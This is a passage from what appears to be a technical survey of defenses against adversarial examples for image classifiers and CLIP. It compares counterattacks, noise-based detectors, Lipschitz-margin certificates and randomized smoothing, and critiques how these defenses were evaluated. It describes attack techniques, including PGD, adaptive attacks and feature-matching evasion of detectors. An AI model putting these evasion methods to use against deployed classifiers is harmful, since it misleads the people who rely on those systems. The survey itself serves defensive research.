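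The choice of attack probably contributes too. The CLIP paper measured false stability on PGD images. FAB images, which weak noise often corrects, might not look stable in CLIP.

The theoretical explanation in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* is weaker than the measurement. It holds that PGD follows the directions in which the embedding changes fastest, so random noise, which points in no particular direction, has little effect at the attacked image. But random noise has no particular direction at a clean image either. To first order, the expected squared drift under uniform noise of up to $\epsilon$ is

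$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E(x'+n) - E(x')\|^2 \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{3} \sum_{j,i} \left(\frac{\partial E_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the embedding's values and $i$ over the pixel values. An attacked image can be steadier only if this sum of squared slopes is smaller there, and the argument doesn't show why PGD should end at such a point.

### Successors to the counterattack

Increasing the distance from the received embedding moves the image away from a wrong answer without moving it towards the right one. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that after a counterattack the embedding can drift towards texts unrelated to the image, the strongest competing class often wins, and the result varies when the defender flips the image or adds slight noise. It proposes requiring consistent answers across flipped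 and noisy versions of the image. *FPT-Noise* (2025) keeps the counterattack but adapts its strength to each image.

Malik and colleagues keep the counterattack's objective but replace its threshold. They add noise of 24/255 and counterattack only if the embedding drifts by more than 0.85. Previously, low drift triggered the defense. The table gives average accuracies in percent over eight datasets for a larger CLIP model attacked with 100-step PGD at 4/255.

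| Defense | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise of 48/255 on every image | about 65.5 | 60.5 |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3 | 70.9 |
| Counterattack, original threshold | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| Counterattack, high-noise threshold | 73.2 | 69.6 |

The new threshold spares 90% of clean images and recovers most of the lost clean accuracy. Malik and colleagues chose this threshold, 0.85, on the same eight datasets, which favors their method somewhat, but a similar gain appears on ImageNet and four of its variants. Plain strong noise (second row), which needs no gradients, comes within about ten points of the counterattack on attacked images and beats the original version on clean ones.

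They also examined R-TPT, which averages the predictions for many altered copies of an image and tunes the text prompts for each one. Weighted averaging alone gave 61.55% accuracy on attacked images, and prompt tuning added only 0.4 points.

Other successors correct the embedding instead of the image. *ATAC* flips and rotates the image in five ways and measures how the embedding shifts each time. The embedding of an attacked image tends to shift in the same direction each time, so when the five directions agree closely, the method corrects the embedding along their average. Over 13 datasets, *ATAC* reports 80.9% accuracy on images attacked at 4/255, against 19.7% for the counterattack.

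That figure is too high to be a robust accuracy. An attacker can always submit the clean image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which averages only about 60% for this method on the same datasets. On Country211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photo was taken, the method correctly classifies 16.5% of clean images and 65.6% of attacked ones.

A PGD attack reveals the true label because it uses that label to push the image's embedding away from the matching text. A defense that detects the direction of the push can reverse it, which can recover the right label even for images that CLIP misclassifies without an attack. *ATAC* acknowledges that it exploits this flaw and reports that it still outperforms other defenses against attacks that lack this flaw. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) bases its whole defense on the direction of the push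 and reports 99.4% accuracy under attack on Caltech101, a set of object photos on which CLIP's clean accuracy is usually about 85%.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares several of these methods at four attack radii using 100-step PGD. Its CIFAR-10 results include AOM, which averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding towards or past that average. Accuracies are in percent.

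| Defense | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | 81.3 | 24.4 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| AOM | 55.1 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 76.7 | 29.0 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 84.5 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.5 |

A 16/255 attacker can make every change that a 1/255 attacker can, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the allowed perturbation grows. Yet the measured accuracy of ReACT-CLIP does rise, and AOM scores 28 points higher at 4/255 than on clean images. These attacks were evidently far weaker than the worst case for the defended models.

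The counterattack's results vary widely between papers. *TTP* (2025), which adds trainable padding around the image, reports an average of 6.8% for the counterattack under 100-step PGD at 4/255, while Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% with a larger CLIP model. In *Backdoor as Probe*, the anti-adversary layer reaches 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and the counterattack 18.4%, although the original CLIP comparison ranked the counterattack higher. A layer that only reinforced the current prediction could not correct images that already fool CLIP, so this result probably comes from steps large enough to carry the image past the small region where the prediction is wrong, as strong noise does. A ranking from any one of these papers is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare with other models, datasets or settings.

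### Attackers who know the counterattack

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* formulates an attack on its own defense but reports no accuracy under it. In this attack, the attacker approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and increases the classification loss on the resulting image. Malik and colleagues likewise compute their attacks on undefended CLIP. They argue that this is appropriate because their noise serves only to detect attacks, but an attacker can also optimize against a detector.

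Later papers did test against attackers who know the defense. In *ATAC*, both the counterattack and the paper's own correction lost most but not all of their robustness to such attackers. *T-VSS* (2026), which also averages over altered copies, evaluated its method and several rivals against PGD with EOT, taking gradients through both the random alterations and the defense's optimization. Its method ranked first in all four combinations of network and dataset, but the paper still lists robustness to such attackers as future work and warns that they could exploit the alterations themselves.

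*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* combines BPDA with EOT and reports that the resulting images fool undefended CLIP much less often. The paper calls this overfitting to the defense, but an attacker facing the defended model does not need to fool the undefended one.

In all these tests, the researchers who designed a defense also designed the attack on it. No independent group has yet evaluated the CLIP counterattack or its successors in a study like that of Croce and colleagues.

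### Perturbing the image before the attack

In all the methods so far, the defender receives an image that may already have been attacked and has to infer the original. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) propose A5 (Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks), in which the defender perturbs the original image before anyone can attack it. The defender chooses this perturbation so that every later attack up to a given size will fail.

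The linear cat-and-dog classifier from the first section shows how much the order of attack and defense matters. The cat image has a margin of 1.00, and an attack of 8/255 lowers it to −0.93. A defender who receives the attacked image and reinforces the current prediction makes the error worse. A defender who moves first doesn't have to guess anything about the attack. They can shift every useful pixel value by 8/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, which raises the margin to 2.93. The same attack then lowers the margin to 1.00, so the classifier still answers correctly.

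In a deep network, the worst-case margin is harder to compute. A5 uses software that bounds the network's outputs over the whole ball around the perturbed image, and adjusts the perturbation to improve those bounds. The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the method. Frosio and Kautz report better certified results than earlier defenses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favors A5, because the earlier defenses could not modify the images they had to protect.

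An owner who knows what the image shows can use the true label to compute a separate perturbation. For other cases, Frosio and Kautz train a second network that produces the perturbation in one pass without the label. This network can only strengthen what the classifier tends to predict, so it may also protect a wrong prediction.

To perturb an image before an attacker does, the defender must control the original. A company can treat its product photos before publishing them, and Frosio and Kautz also apply the method to the design of physical objects. The method does not protect a service that classifies images uploaded by strangers, because the attacker supplies the image and leaves out the defensive perturbation.

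### Which method for which model

For an adversarially trained classifier, the retests give no reason to add any of the corrections applied after the attack. The anti-adversary layer is the fastest of them, though inference still takes eight times as long as with the static model, and it can hinder query attacks that depend on probabilities. Contrastive reversal takes 407 times as long as the static model and left its network slightly weaker. A more robust static network would be a better use of the same computation.

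Ordinary CLIP differs because it has no robustness to lose and may be impractical to retrain. *ATAC* reports that processing 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with plain CLIP, 18 with its own correction, 21 with the counterattack and 916 with R-TPT. The counterattack is therefore fast enough to be practical, and it helps against attackers who use CLIP's public weights without considering the defense. Strong random noise is worth trying first, since it needs only one pass through the encoder and no gradients. Malik and colleagues' threshold is the better choice where most images are clean, because it leaves nine in ten of them unchanged.

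If an attacker may learn of the defense, adversarial training is again the safer choice for CLIP. PMG-AFT averages 28.8% accuracy under attack at 1/255, compared with 39.2% for the counterattack, and its clean accuracy is only 42.3%. But the attacker in PMG-AFT's test had full access to everything the model does, while the attacker in the counterattack's test did not. Training on a larger scale narrows the gap further. DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on about a billion images, averages 49.9% on Malik and colleagues' eight datasets with no correction at test time.

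## Flagging or certifying an input instead of correcting it

A corrective perturbation has to move an image to the right class, which the defender doesn't know. Local smoothness also supports two less ambitious tasks. The defender can flag an input whose prediction is too easy to change and refuse to answer. The defender can also certify a prediction by computing a distance within which no attack can change it.

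### Early detectors and the attacks on them

Random noise rarely corrects an image attacked with PGD, but it can still reveal the attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, observed that noise changes a clean image's logits in no particular direction, while on an attacked image it tends to push them back towards the true class. Their detector works as follows:

1. Find the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and compute the difference $z_c - z_{\hat{y}}$ for every other class $c$.
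2. Add random noise to the image many times and average the change in each difference.
3. Subtract the mean change on clean training images and divide by the standard deviation, separately for each pair of classes.
4. Flag the image if any of these standardized changes exceeds its threshold. The thresholds limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Suppose a network labels an image a dog, and noise raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit by 1.5 on average. If this change averages 0.2 for clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardized change is 3.25. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image, and it can also correct the label to cat.

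Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They also claimed that an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it.

Hu and colleagues (2019) also used noise. Their first criterion, as described in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022), is that random noise should not change the predicted label of a natural image. In *Attack as Defense* (2021), Zhao and colleagues instead attacked each image, measured how much effort it took to change the prediction, and flagged the images that took unusually little.

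In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, including those of Roth and Hu. Almost all thirteen papers had already reported an attack designed with knowledge of the defense, but those attacks were too weak. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) relays Tramèr and colleagues' objection to Roth's detector that a test built for certain adversarial examples may not work for all of them.

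Tramèr and colleagues found one technique that works against many detectors. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and perturbs their own image until the network's internal features match those of the clean image. A detector that relies on these features then has little information with which to tell the two images apart.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded ten other detectors. It concludes that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

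### How large a margin an attack can leave

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base their detector on a limit that applies to every attack. Let $m(x)$ be the margin of the class the network predicts at $x$, which is never negative. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$, which the network assigns to class $y$, to a point $x'$, which it assigns to class $j$. The difference $z_y - z_j$ is at least $m(x)$ at $x$ and at most $-m(x')$ at $x'$, so the attack must lower it by at least $m(x) + m(x')$.

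Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits under the $\ell_2$ norm. If $z_y$ changes by $a$ and $z_j$ by $b$, then $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le L\|x' - x\|_2$. The difference between the two logits changes by at most $|a| + |b|$, which is never more than $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Therefore

$$m(x) + m(x') \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|x' - x\|_2.$$

Because $m(x)$ cannot be negative, every adversarial input from a successful attack within a radius $\epsilon$ has a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. A defender who knows $L$ can therefore catch all such attacks by flagging every input with a margin at or below this threshold, regardless of the attack algorithm or what the attacker knows.

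The drawback is that the defender can also flag clean images, as the linear cat-and-dog classifier shows. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the factor is 2, so the threshold for an attack of 8/255 is 2 × 30.72 × 8/255, or 1.93. The attacked image has a margin of 0.93 and the clean one has a margin of 1.00, so the defender flags both.

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a radius of 0.3, the rule flagged every successful attack but also 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 1.0, it flagged 95% of the clean images.

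### Flagging when the Lipschitz constant is unknown

For an ordinary pretrained network, the defender has no useful upper bound on $L$. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from a short attack on the received image $x'$. Let $m_{\hat{y}}$ be the margin of the class predicted at $x'$, which becomes negative where another class wins. Their basic detector has four steps:

1. Record the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and its margin $m_{\hat{y}}(x')$.
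2. Take up to ten gradient steps that raise the loss of $\hat{y}$, staying within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ from $x'$. Stop as soon as the prediction changes, and call the endpoint $x''$.
3. Estimate the constant as $L' = \dfrac{m_{\hat{y}}(x') - m_{\hat{y}}(x'')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$.
4. Flag the input if $m_{\hat{y}}(x') + m_{\hat{y}}(x'') \le \sqrt{2}\, L' \epsilon$.

Substituting the third step into the fourth gives $m_{\hat{y}}(x'') \le 0$. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out, and the detector flags an input exactly when the short attack changes its prediction (or produces a tie).

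The clean original is always within $\epsilon$ of a successfully attacked image, so the detector can detect the attack if its ten-step search finds that point or another with a different label. It therefore doesn't need the difference in smoothness that Hedge Defense relies on.

A refined version also climbs from $x'$ to a nearby point where $\hat{y}$ has a larger margin, and flags the input if it is far from this point relative to the margin there. This version flags every input whose prediction the short attack changes, and some whose prediction it nearly changes.

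The formal guarantee for pretrained networks is much weaker than the one for a known $L$. It covers an attacked image only if $L'$ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{m(x) + m(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\|x' - x\|_2},$$

and computing $L^*$ requires the clean original. Researchers can check this condition in an experiment, but a defender who receives an unknown image cannot. For the basic detector, the condition can hold only if the short attack has changed the prediction, in which case the detector has already flagged the image. The share of attacks that Zhang and colleagues call certified therefore adds no protection beyond the detection rate.

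The table gives the basic detector's results against multi-step gradient attacks. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are ImageNet networks, the second of them a transformer.

| Network | Radius $\epsilon$ | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 100.0% | 29.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.5 | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 94.9% | 7.0% |
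| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.5 | 98.4% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 14.0% |

On ViT-B/16 at a radius of 0.1, Zhao's detector caught 89.5% of attacks with 11.2% false alarms, so the newer method caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

However, the radii are small. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so even an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 allows a typical change of only 0.66/255 per value. Zhang and colleagues also tested the refined detector with the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the ordinary VGG16. At a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack radius on CIFAR-10, it flagged 90.5% of clean images.

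### A defense-aware attack on the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Since the detector flags small margins, their attack uses 100 optimization steps to find the misclassified image with the largest margin within the radius. On CIFAR-10, the detectors still flagged every successful attack. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.1, the basic detector's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 87.4%. But the attack changed only 14.1% of predictions, so it both fooled the network and escaped detection on just 1.8% of images. The highest figure at any radius was 2.8% for the basic detector and 0.9% for the refined one.

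This attack never runs the detector, though. A large wrong-class margin makes the defender's search harder, but to evade detection the attacker only needs a misclassified image from which the detector's ten gradient steps don't leave the wrong class. An attack could search for such images directly, for example where the gradient is nearly zero or points in a misleading direction. Until someone tries such attacks, the high detection rates are upper bounds, like the early results for other defenses.

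The certified share was more sensitive. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, it fell from 76.4% under the standard attack to 9.0% under the defense-aware one. A guarantee that is supposed to hold against any attack shouldn't depend this much on which one is used. Searching harder for a large $L'$ raised the share to 98.0%, but this takes more computation and causes more false alarms.

### What refusing to answer costs

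Wu and colleagues' second attack on the predicted label amounts to a test of the same rule on the TRADES network. The rule did badly at correcting predictions, but it looks better for flagging them. Only 19 wrong answers would get through, but the system would refuse 64% of the attacked images, including 2,551 that the network had classified correctly. Without an attack, it would still refuse about a third of the images that the network gets right.

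Tuning cannot eliminate these false alarms. A detector that catches every successful attack within $\epsilon$ by this rule must refuse every clean image within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. It therefore classifies clean images correctly only where the static model is already robust. Adversarial training lowers the false-alarm rate by moving more images away from the boundary, as the VGG16 results show.

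Attackers can also exploit refusals by pushing an image close to the boundary without crossing it, so that the system refuses an input it would have classified correctly. The 2,551 correct answers that the system refused are of this kind, even though the attacker was not aiming for refusals.

### Certificates from the margin

The margin inequality also gives the $\ell_2$ version of the guaranteed radius from the first section. Since the margin at the attacked point cannot be negative, an attacker cannot change the prediction at $x$ within a distance of

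$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a margin of 1.2 and $L = 2$, the radius is $1.2/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.42. The smallest change in the logits that removes this margin lowers the leading logit by 0.6 and raises the runner-up by 0.6. This change has a length of about 0.85, which is $L$ times the radius.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result for deep networks and measured how much the certificate underestimates the true distance. On a small network with ordinary training, their upper bound on $L$ was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. That estimate was 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the distance implied by the local estimate. Together, these factors made the certified radius about 80 times smaller than that perturbation, mostly because of the loose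 bound on $L$.

They remedy this by including the bound in training. For a target radius $c$, they add $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the logit of every class except the true one before computing the loss. The network then has to learn a margin large enough to offset this addition, or reduce $L$.

Later networks fix the Lipschitz constant in advance by limiting each layer's constant to at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, and computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network's margin is only 0.34, yet it gives a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless $L$ is known.

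Certificates can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common source of error is an iterative method that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. Stopping it early underestimates $L$ and makes the certified radius too large.

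### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, in the form developed by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, needs no bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. If the leading class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

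$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging over the noise limits the rate at which $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ can change to $1/\sigma$ for every class $c$, however irregular the original network is. The difference between two classes' values can therefore change at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the difference by this rate gives the formula.

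The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, which can differ from the static model's prediction. It is also probabilistic, because the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. For example, if all 1,000 copies agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91, so 100 times as much computation increases it by only about half.

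### Certified radii and the usual attack radius

Both certificates measure distance by the $\ell_2$ norm, while most of the tests of Hedge Defense allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the $\ell_2$ distance is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

The certified $\ell_2$ radii of 0.42 and 0.64 are too small to cover an attack that changes each of an image's 3072 pixel values by up to 8/255, which can move the image a distance of about 1.74. Divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, these radii cover changes of only about 1.9/255 and 2.9/255 per pixel value. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$, or about 128/255 per pixel value, could certify the full distance only if the classifier assigned at least 99.97% of noisy copies to the same class. However, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.42 also covers a change of 107/255 to a single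 pixel value, which a limit of 8/255 rules out.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison shows how quickly certified robustness falls as the radius grows. They used several certified classifiers as detectors that flag any image with a certified radius below $\epsilon$. The clean images that a detector does not flag are those with a certificate of at least $\epsilon$, which gives the following shares for CIFAR-10:

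| Radius | SortNet | CRM | Smoothed VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.0% | 74.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.3 | 41.0% | 32.0% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 4.0% | 35.0% |

CRM is a classifier trained for large margins and a small Lipschitz constant. The smoothed VGG16 was trained on noisy images, and its prediction is a vote over 512 noisy copies of the input with $\sigma = 0.25$. These shares are upper limits on certified accuracy because they include images with stable but wrong predictions.

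The figures in the SortNet column are uncertain because they differ from the 89.5%, 68.5% and 41.5% that Zhang and colleagues' own threshold rule implies for the same network. The two sets should agree, because comparing the margin with $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ is the same as comparing the certified radius with $\epsilon$. Using the factor 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ in one of them could explain part of the gap.

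SortNet and CRM date from 2022 and 2023, so newer networks may do better. Brau and colleagues describe two newer ones. BRONet (2025) uses a loss that stops increasing the margin on images where it is already large, which leaves more capacity for the others. LipNeXt (2026) extends Lipschitz-constrained networks to billions of parameters. More training data also helps, as it does for adversarial training. Generated images have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy, and one study of CIFAR-10 found that doubling the training set adds about 5 points. Transformers lag because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

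The best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy at 8/255, a far larger perturbation than any in the table, but that accuracy is not guaranteed. A certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented, whereas corrective perturbations have only withstood the attacks researchers have tried. Hedge Defense's apparent gains disappeared once Croce and colleagues used stronger attacks.

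### When to flag and when to certify

Flagging makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal and the system has another way to handle the input. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a content platform that sends doubtful uploads to human reviewers and a face-recognition gate that asks for a second form of identification. If false alarms are the greater concern, a method by Shumailov and colleagues certifies that flagged inputs are adversarial, but it can miss attacks.

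Certifying is the better choice when the defender needs proof, can choose or train the network, and expects only small changes in $\ell_2$ distance. A Lipschitz-constrained network adds almost no time per image. A defender who cannot retrain the network can still use smoothing, but it is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, smoothing took 3.76 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.19 seconds for the basic detector. Smoothing also works poorly on a network that was not trained on noisy images. On the ordinarily trained VGG16, it certified only 39.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.1, about half the share it certified after training with noise.
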